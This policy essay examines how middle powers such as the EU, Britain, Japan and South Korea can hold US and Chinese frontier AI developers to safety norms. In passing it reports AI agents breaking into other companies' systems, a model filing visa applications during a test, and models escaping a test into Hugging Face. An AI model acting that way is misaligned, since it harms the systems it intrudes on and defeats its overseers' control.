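# How middle powers can hold frontier AI companies to norms when the companies sit in the United States and China

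## Companies in two countries, effects in all the others

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Nearly all of them are based in the United States (for example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) or China (for example, Alibaba and DeepSeek), but their users live almost everywhere. A hospital in Seoul or a ministry in Paris can come to depend on a model that a company in California can change or withdraw, and a criminal in another country can use the same model against either of them. Most governments therefore have a stake in how these companies behave but little direct authority over them.

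A company's home state is the country where it has its headquarters and whose law governs it as a company. A host state is any other country where the company sells, operates or causes effects. The roles depend on the company, so the United States is OpenAI's home state and one of DeepSeek's host states. A middle power has real economic and diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer of its own. Examples include the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada, as well as the European Union as a bloc of such states. AI policy writer Anton Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) uses a rougher shorthand, the G20 without the United States and China, which would also include India and Brazil.

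The idea that middle powers should act together gained support in January 2026, when Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned them at the World Economic Forum in Davos that they would be "on the menu" if they were not "at the table". Much of what they want from frontier AI companies takes the form of norms, which are shared expectations of how developers should behave, whether or not a law backs them.

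### Who may claim authority over a company

International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. Cedric Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, describes the power to make rules as a state's power to apply its law to people, things and activities, and the power to enforce them as its power to compel compliance or punish a breach. States have wide freedom to make rules that affect foreigners but very little freedom to enforce those rules abroad.

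A state can regulate a company on several grounds, and three matter most here. One is territory, which lets a state regulate what happens on its own soil. Selling a product there is often enough of a connection, which is how the EU came to apply its data protection law to American technology companies that want European users. The EU's top court applied this principle broadly in 2011, when it let the EU charge foreign airlines for a whole flight's emissions because the aircraft took off from or landed at a European airport.

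A state may also regulate on the basis of nationality, which lets it govern its own nationals wherever they act. States use this power over companies incorporated on their territory, for instance by requiring them to check for human rights abuses in their foreign operations. Ryngaert notes in *International jurisdiction law* that hardly anyone contests the principle.

The third ground, effects, is the most disputed. In 1945, in a case against the aluminium company Alcoa, a US appeals court held that American competition law could apply to agreements made abroad if they affected the American market. Other governments objected, and some passed blocking laws that forbade their companies to give evidence to foreign authorities. A company facing both a foreign demand for evidence and a blocking law could not comply with both.

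These grounds have no formal ranking, so in principle a middle power has a respectable claim to set rules for a foreign AI developer. Its claim to enforce those rules is weaker, because a state can enforce its law only on its own territory and depends on other states' cooperation elsewhere.

Suppose South Korea requires every developer with Korean users to report serious safety incidents, and an American company refuses. The South Korean government can fine the company's Korean office, seize its Korean assets or order networks to block the service. But it cannot search the company's servers in California, question its engineers under oath or stop a training run. The US government can do these things if US law allows it. A company's home state has power over its headquarters, its staff and its model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the trained model. The home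 state also controls the licences a company may need to supply products to foreigners. These controls can apply abroad. US rules cover some chip-making equipment built in other countries, on the ground that the makers used American technology.

Some writers doubt that states, home or host, are still the actors that matter. In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Lindsay Newman (2026) argues that private companies reached the table before the middle powers did, and points out that Nvidia's market value is close to Germany's annual output. But market value and annual output measure different things, and neither shows who can compel whom. A US export-control order in June 2026 is better evidence, because it led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users. Newman's argument is stronger for host states, which have no comparable power. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* raises the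 possibility that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation.

### How concentrated the industry is

The most common measure of concentration is a count of "notable" models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counts 59 such models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, reports the same three figures. Canada, France, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United Kingdom had one each.

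Readers will also see the figures 50, 30 and 5, which come from the survey's first edition in April 2026. South Korea's science ministry then asked Stanford to recheck the Korean entries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

The count by country is a rough guide to the frontier. Researchers choose the models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or drew many citations, and a model whose authors work in two countries counts for both. A country can therefore have several notable models and no frontier developer. Still, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 45 of the 102 models on the list, so a norm that bound a handful of companies would cover much of the field.

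Money is far more lopsided than models. The table uses Stanford HAI's figures for both.

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 285.9 |
| China | 35 | 12.4 |
| South Korea | 8 | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5.9 |
| France | 1 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 1 | 4.3 |
| Japan | not listed | 1.1 |

The five middle powers in the table together attracted about 6% of the American sum. The Chinese figure understates the national effort because it leaves out state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

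Computing power follows a similar pattern. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and analysis from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. Ownership matters as well as location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and some of their data centres are in middle powers.

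France, Canada and South Korea are partial exceptions. Mistral, in Paris, develops its own models but relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Cohere, in Toronto, builds models for businesses, though Canada had only one model on the 2025 list. South Korea has the broadest group, with LG, Upstage, SK Telecom, Naver and NC AI, and five of its eight models came out of a government programme. But Brookings judges that Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

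Google DeepMind is the odd case because it has its headquarters in London but is owned by Google's American parent company. Stanford HAI counts its models as Google's. Britain can claim territorial jurisdiction over DeepMind's offices and staff, which it cannot do over OpenAI's in San Francisco, but it has no authority over the parent company in California.

### What holding a company to a norm requires

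Four norms come up again and again in dealings between governments and frontier developers:

- Developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, and preferably let outsiders test it too.
- They should publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks they look for and what they will do on finding them.
- They should report serious incidents to the authorities.
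- They should give foreign users fair access, so that a customer in Osaka does not lose a service on terms that a customer in Ohio would never face.

To hold a company to any of these norms, a government needs to be able to observe what the company does and penalize it for a breach. The penalty can be a fine, but it can also be lost sales, a lost public contract, a damaged reputation or the loss of something the company needs from the country. The government needs both abilities because without a penalty it can only complain about a breach, and without observation it will rarely have occasion to use even a heavy penalty.

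Compliance is easier to check for some norms than for others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and users notice within minutes when a service disappears. It is much harder to know whether the company followed its framework, whether its tests were any good, or whether it kept an incident quiet. To find out, a government needs people inside the company, documents, or access to the model before release.

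Leading AI companies now disclose less about how they build their models. Developers released 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, or how much data and time went into training them. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outside researchers to audit development and verify safety claims. Segal adds that the leading companies understand the technology better than regulators do, so even a government with full access might not know what to look for.

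Most leading models run on the developer's own servers, so the developer can correct or withdraw them after a complaint. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Several Chinese companies release near-frontier models this way. Middle powers therefore have to apply most of their pressure before such a model is released.

### Why the older bargain with foreign companies is a poor guide

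Host governments have faced powerful foreign companies before, above all in oil and mining. The standard account of how they gained bargaining power is the "obsolescing bargain", set out by the economist Raymond Vernon in 1971. Before a company invests, it can choose among countries, so the host offers generous terms. Then the company builds wells, mines and pipelines that it cannot move. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes these assets as turning into hostages. The host can now raise taxes, add conditions or even take the property, which makes the original bargain obsolete.

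Even in mining, the outcome was not guaranteed. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built up allies inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no local allies, got nothing. When Canada tried to take more control of its oil through the National Energy Program, foreign oil companies defeated the policy by moving rigs out of the country, cancelling investments and enlisting the US government. American AI companies could also turn to the US government for help.

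The model fits manufacturers and technology companies much less well. Their investments are smaller and easier to move, and their main asset is knowledge, which a host country cannot seize along with a factory. The host also stays dependent on a company that keeps bringing in new technology. In Mexico's car industry, the government's position was strongest when manufacturers were seeking access to the market, and it weakened once they were integrated into the local economy.

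A host state has less to seize from a frontier AI developer than from a copper mining company. It may contain the developer's users and a sales office, while the weights, the researchers and the work on the next model stay in the company's home country. Data centres are the closest equivalent to a mine. Google has announced $6.4 billion of cloud investment in Germany and Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for India, and neither company can move the buildings elsewhere. But a government that seized a data centre would get only the building and its chips, with no claim on the model the developer releases six months later.

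If the Mexican pattern holds for AI, a host state has the most influence before a product launches or while few people rely on it. Waiting would then weaken its position, whereas Vernon's theory predicts the opposite for an oil well. The comparison is loose, since a carmaker builds plants and an AI company may need only a website. But even where the host does not gain bargaining power over time, Eden and colleagues propose keeping the part of the theory that says the result depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints, and that the two sides bargain repeatedly. The practical question for middle powers is which of their resources a frontier developer or its home government wants.

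### Four views and the questions that divide them

Governments and analysts have proposed four approaches. One is to persuade Washington or Beijing to set the rule, because the companies' home governments have enforcement powers that no host country has. Another is to set market-access conditions, which a company must meet before or while it offers a product in a country. The EU is best placed to do this because few companies want to give up its customers.

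Supporters of testing agreements would rely on safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A developer lets the institute examine a model, often before release, and gets expert findings in return. Others argue that a middle power acting alone will get little by any of these routes. They think middle powers should first gain joint bargaining power by pooling their markets, their public purchasing and their chokepoints, the parts of the AI supply chain that few suppliers control and that are hard to replace.

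The four can be combined, and some governments are trying to. They compete for money and diplomatic attention, however, and they rest on different beliefs about how companies and home states behave. Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Can a home government close the channel, for example by forbidding a company to share a model with a foreign institute?
- When a host state sets a condition, do companies comply, hold back products or leave the market?
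- Do companies keep promises that nobody can enforce?
- Do the channels reach Chinese developers, or only American ones?

The answers would affect the four views differently. If companies drop unenforceable promises once they become inconvenient, voluntary testing agreements are worth little, but market-access conditions could still work. Evidence that companies prefer to withhold their best models from strict countries would do more to weaken the case for those conditions. A home government willing to block middle powers' influence over its companies threatens almost every route. That includes relying on the home government's own rules, because a middle power that depends on them has nothing to fall back on when, for example, Washington changes its rules.

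## The case for working through the home governments

A home government's power over a developer matters most before a model's release, when a host government has nothing to block. Developers often use new models before anyone outside the company sees them. Harm can begin at that stage, for example if thieves copy a model's weights or an unreleased model breaks into another company's systems. Only the home government can send in inspectors that early or punish executives who keep them out.

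A home-state rule also reaches more countries than a host-state one, because developers usually train one model and sell it everywhere. Suppose US law made OpenAI test each model for its ability to help hackers and fix what the tests found. Everyone using the model in Osaka would get the fixed version, including criminals. If Japan helped persuade Washington to pass that law, it would have protected itself through diplomacy, without needing its own inspectors or a market big enough to give it leverage over developers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that AI risks that cross borders need a minimum of global governance, which is "a non-starter without the US and its powerful AI companies".

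On this view, a middle power should focus mainly on influencing the rules that Washington adopts, and also Beijing's, since China has binding rules of its own. How much this can achieve depends on what the American rules require and how far a foreign government can change them.

### American rules in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on frontier developers. The federal measures are all voluntary, and the binding duties come from three states.

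| Measure | Starts | What developers do under it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal executive order | June 2026 | Can give the government up to 30 days' access before release to other partners | No |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| Federal task force's demand | October 2026 | Report rogue behaviour by models and fix it at once | No |
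| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yes |

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing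 the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. This limited release may come well before the public one.

Section 3(c) rules out using the order as authority for a compulsory licence. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order also has no penalties for companies that stay out, though they expect such companies to be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts and getting early access to federal security resources.

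Washington has been much firmer in practice than the order suggests. Ten days after signing it, the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and in July the administration approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these steps together as a licensing regime without a statute. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

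This is encouraging for middle powers in one respect, because it shows that Washington can hold back a model within days when it wants to. But the criteria are not public. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. That month a coalition letter published by ARI (2026) asked Trump to release it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments as one of those questions. Governments such as Canada's or Japan's cannot plan around the framework until they know the answer.

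The September accord is public and short. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and on 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers:

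- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and none of the accord's four layers requires anyone to send them to the US government, let alone a foreign one.

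In October the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's task force on advanced AI, told developers to report rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the instruction was prompted by an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) identifies no new rules behind the warning. One of the vice chairs is to build a reporting system that gives the government early notice of breaches and hacks.

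On 3 December the six companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. In the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, but only "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The timetable is the only one of these steps that the companies have promised to announce, so it is the only one that a foreign government can be sure of checking from outside.

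### State laws that foreigners can read

State law is more useful to outsiders because much of it requires companies to publish information. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to post their safety frameworks on their websites. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developers owe these duties to California, but an official in Seoul can read the framework on the day it appears, without South Korea having to pass a law, negotiate or threaten anyone.

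The law also makes these documents more reliable than a voluntary promise. A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. So if a middle power's safety institute finds that a model behaves in ways the company's framework said it would prevent, the institute can take that evidence to the attorney general. But the institute cannot sue, and the attorney general does not have to act on the evidence.

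Some of the most valuable information is still not public. Incident reports go to California's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries. Companies may also redact parts of their frameworks to protect trade secrets or US national security. A hospital in Lyon that uses the model involved in an incident might not learn of the incident until a year later, from a summary that does not name the developer.

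New York and Illinois add to this from January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further on verification, as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A foreign government would gain most from these audits if it could read the results.

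These laws are exposed to attack from Washington. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, recalls that in December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and that in March 2026 the White House proposed a single national standard. The sponsors of one federal draft, a Republican and a Democrat, call much of the state work "serious" in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* but argue that AI risks do not stop at state lines. (They do not stop at national borders either, which is the middle powers' whole complaint.)

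### What Congress might pass

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in 2026. It would license independent organisations to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed. A separate auditor would then certify that the company follows it. FAI, a Washington think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far because it does not write technical standards into law.

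Two details of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) matter to foreigners. Under the bill, a developer "deploys" a model by offering it to others in "interstate or foreign commerce", so duties that attach to deployment would cover a model that an American company offered only abroad. The bill's broad list of critical safety incidents also includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control over the model, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

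But the bill would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the duties that give outsiders information about the companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that nothing in it ties the override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state rules would stay blocked. Foreign governments could then end up with less information than they have now. The commentary argues that adding one sentence to the bill would fix this, and a middle power's embassy could reasonably ask for that sentence.

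Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants much more. In June 2026 his company proposed binding rules with fines linked to global revenue, and said state laws should stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict, as Quartz (2026) reported. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed five things for federal law:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
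- evaluators who work inside the companies
- government power to block dangerous training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor

He opposes a general pause. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the wait to itself.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The term means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, often by burdening smaller rivals. Sacks had raised a similar concern in October about an earlier bill, which he said Anthropic had written. The bill counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as frontier, and Sacks said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In September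 he had told Amodei that the leading companies needed nobody's permission to slow down, according to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026).

The point about the threshold is fair, since computing gets cheaper and a fixed number covers more companies every year. Congress could address this by raising the number over time or adding a revenue test, as New York did. But it is a weak argument against having evaluators inside the largest companies. Industry influence also seems to have weakened American rules at least once. A May draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30.

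Federal legislation is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members to want strict rules. But any bill would need either the signature of a president who prefers light regulation or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic.

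### How a middle power can influence the rule

A foreign government can bargain with Washington by offering things the administration wants. The administration's AI strategy aims to have other countries adopt American AI systems, hardware and standards, so each ministry that chooses an American model advances that aim slightly. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the June export-control order set the aim back by encouraging governments that already wanted AI of their own. Allies can therefore credibly argue to American officials that adoption abroad depends on foreign customers trusting the models and being able to keep using them. They have regular occasions to do so, such as the G7 leaders' meeting in Evian on 17 June, five days after the order, which the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended.

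Technology agreements offer a more routine channel. The United States signed one with Britain in September 2025 and others with Japan and South Korea the following month. All three provide for joint work between CAISI and the partner's safety institute on how to measure and test AI models. Influence through them would be technical and slow. If British and American testers agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, their method may become part of American practice without any politician having to defend a foreign demand.

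The agreements warrant caution for two reasons. First, none is legally binding, and Washington can use them as leverage over partners that value them. In December 2025 it suspended work under the British agreement while it pressed London on trade, including Britain's tax on digital services. Second, the agreements connect the partners to CAISI, which sits in the Commerce Department, while the June order gave the key decision to the NSA. Commerce has only a consulting role, which was added to the order late, according to BGR. Britain and Canada can instead use their long-standing intelligence ties with the NSA, but South Korea's ties are weaker.

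Shared evidence may work better than either. American policy in 2026 has followed particular scares. The hacking abilities of Mythos led to the June order, the break-ins by AI agents came shortly before the accord, and a model that applied for visas led to the reporting demand. In each case the news came from an American company. A foreign safety institute that found a similar danger and gave Washington the proof could plausibly have the same effect, without having to win an argument about regulation in general. The institute would need skilled staff and access to the models, which few middle powers have.

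The timing is also good. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Washington would give up little by granting a request made before then, such as one for the new incident-reporting system to pass warnings on to allies whose citizens are at risk.

Treaties would last longer than any of this, but the record so far is thin. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024 and has not ratified it. That treaty deals mainly with governments' own use of AI and lets each country decide how to handle private companies. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), agreed in North Carolina in September, opens with industry, productivity and economic growth.

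### How home states came to police bribery abroad

The best precedent for a treaty that works through home governments is the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, which addressed a similar problem. When a company bribes an official in another country, that country often cannot punish the company, or its officials prefer not to, while the company's home country can reach its headquarters, accounts and executives. For a long time most home countries did nothing, and Germany and France even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

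The United States was the exception. In the 1970s more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments, and in 1977 Congress made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. Exporters complained that they were losing contracts to European and Japanese competitors who still paid bribes. In 1988 Congress softened the law somewhat and told the president to seek a matching commitment from the other industrial countries. They agreed to the convention nine years later, and it came into force in 1999. More than 40 countries have joined.

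Each member must make foreign bribery a crime and be able to punish its own companies for it. Article 5 bars prosecutors from considering "national economic interest" or relations with another country. Examiners from two member countries study a third member's law, visit the country, question its prosecutors and companies, and write a report. The country under review can dispute the draft but cannot veto it, and the group publishes the final report. In later rounds, examiners check whether the country has followed the earlier recommendations.

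The British case shows how this can work on a government that is reluctant to act. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by the defence company BAE Systems, citing national security. The other members had no jurisdiction over that decision, but they sent examiners back to London and in 2008 published a severe report on Britain's outdated bribery laws. In 2010 Parliament passed a much stricter law, and BAE paid a $400 million fine in the United States.

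That fine points to a harsher pressure than peer review, the threat of prosecution in the United States. American law also covers foreign companies that list their shares there, so a government that protected its own company could not be sure of keeping it out of court. Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman, in *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011), found that countries were far more likely to enforce their own bribery laws once American authorities had acted against one of their companies. Enforcement is still uneven, and some members have never punished anyone.

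Several of the conditions behind the convention are missing for AI. In 1997 the United States was urging other countries to adopt a law it already had, and American companies wanted their competitors to carry the same burden. There is no federal statute on frontier AI, so American developers have no comparable burden to share. This could change quickly if Congress passed something like Amodei's proposals, because American developers would then have a commercial reason to want a treaty. But the competitors they would most want to bind are Chinese, and China never joined even the bribery convention.

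The OECD also had dozens of home states. Each expected to examine others and be examined itself, which gave all of them a reason to be fair. Frontier AI has two home states, and they are rivals. If middle powers reviewed the United States, they would rarely be examined themselves, and it is hard to see why Washington would accept that without getting something else in return.

The norm against bribery was also clearer. No government defends bribery in public, and a prosecutor can usually recognise a bribe, but experts still disagree about what counts as an adequate safety test. An AI treaty could more easily begin with duties that are simple to verify, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident by a deadline. The three state laws already largely agree on these duties.

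National security would be a harder obstacle than it was for bribery, since the American measurements of covered models are classified from the start. Peers can also do little when the largest member changes its policy. In February 2025 Trump paused new enforcement of the 1977 law, and the other members could only wait until the Justice Department resumed it four months later under narrower guidelines.

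### Rules written for Americans

The main objection to relying on home governments is that they write rules for their own security, and foreigners have no vote. The June order supports this objection. Trump presented it as part of an "America First" cybersecurity effort that also serves American "global AI dominance". Its examples of who should get help with defensive tools are federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, with no mention of allied governments. The order defines the covered models by their hacking abilities alone, so it does not address the concerns of a country more worried about biological weapons or a model's effect on its elections. When American officials do see a danger, they can see keeping foreigners away from the model as a solution, as they did in June.

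Supporters of this view have a good but partial reply. A safety measure inside the company protects foreigners whether or not anyone in Washington cares about them. If an evaluator in San Francisco stops a training run because the model is out of control, that protects Canada as much as California. Stronger security around model weights also protects other countries, since thieves could use a stolen model against anyone. On these risks the interests of home and host states largely coincide, and a middle power loses little by relying on Washington. A government that instead sets its own conditions for American companies still has to reckon with Washington's reaction.

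The reply fails where the interests diverge, most clearly on fair access. An American rule that reserves the strongest models for American hospitals and banks would make the United States safer but leave a hospital in Seoul facing the same attackers with weaker defences. American officials have a strong incentive to write such a rule, and the foreign patients it affects can't vote them out. To secure fair access, a middle power needs to be able to withdraw something the United States values.

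## The case for conditions on market access

A middle power's most obvious leverage is access to its customers. A government can require developers to test their models, report serious incidents and answer officials' questions as a condition of selling in its market. A company that refuses loses those sales. A parliament can set such a condition by ordinary law, without a treaty or US consent.

Supporters of this approach also expect good rules to spread. In 2022 the EU decided that new phones sold there must have a USB-C charging port. Apple changed the iPhone in 2023 and sold the new design everywhere, so buyers in Canada got the port without a Canadian law. If AI safety tests spread the same way, an EU rule would also protect people in Japan.

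### When a rule spreads beyond its market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gives five conditions for it:

- The market is so large that companies would lose more by leaving it than by complying.
- The government has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
- It chooses strict rules, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too.
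- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Investors can shift money abroad to avoid a rule, but 450 million European consumers stay where they are.
- Companies find it too expensive or impractical to make separate versions for different markets.

When all five hold, companies follow the rule worldwide without anyone outside the EU requiring it. Bradford calls this the de facto effect. Other governments may then copy the rule, which is the de jure effect. Companies that already bear the cost of complying have a reason to ask their own governments to do so, since it puts the same burden on their competitors at home. American exporters wanted a bribery treaty for the same reason.

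AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer that tests a model for its ability to help build biological weapons, or protects its weights from theft, does so once for the whole world. But it can label AI-generated images in Europe alone, report an incident to Brussels without telling Seoul, and release a model in the United States before releasing it in Europe. When another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. The Brussels effect is therefore more plausible for rules on how developers build and test models than for rules on how they sell them.

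In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to AI and forecast that parts of the EU's planned AI law would probably spread, both through companies' choices and through copying by other governments. In their analysis, much depended on how early in development a company would have to split its product into two versions. A company that splits a model at the training stage pays for much of the work twice, while adding a notice to the finished product costs little.

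This forecast predates ChatGPT and concerns a draft of the EU's rules that dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. The EU added most of its rules for general-purpose models later. The reasoning about early and late splits still applies to those rules, but the forecast is not evidence that companies have changed their conduct.

### What the EU requires of foreign developers

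The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most developed law of this kind. Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks. For AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models, the Act also covers foreign providers even if only the system's output is used in the EU.

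All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that release their models openly are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds more for models with "systemic risk", and here open release brings no exemption. The developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses
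- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the EU
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the machines it runs on from attackers

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be well before release. It can then argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its abilities or its number of business users.

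A developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative must keep the model's documents for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions, so officials have someone within the EU to contact. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

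The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and, if necessary, require access to it, including its source code. It can order a developer to fix a problem, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

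An amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act but left these powers on schedule. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

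The AI Office used its new powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler contrasts this with the "very cooperative" supervision before August. His firm acts as representative for such developers, so he has seen the change from their side. Ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer can itself bring a fine.

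Capacity to enforce is the weaker part of the EU's position. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical specialists but no power to impose fines. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may tell it where to look, but someone still has to check the reports.

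Officials also hear about some dangers late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, Yicai reported. Market conditions are weakest before a model is released, which is when a home government's powers matter most. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so these duties may largely not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

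### South Korea and Japan

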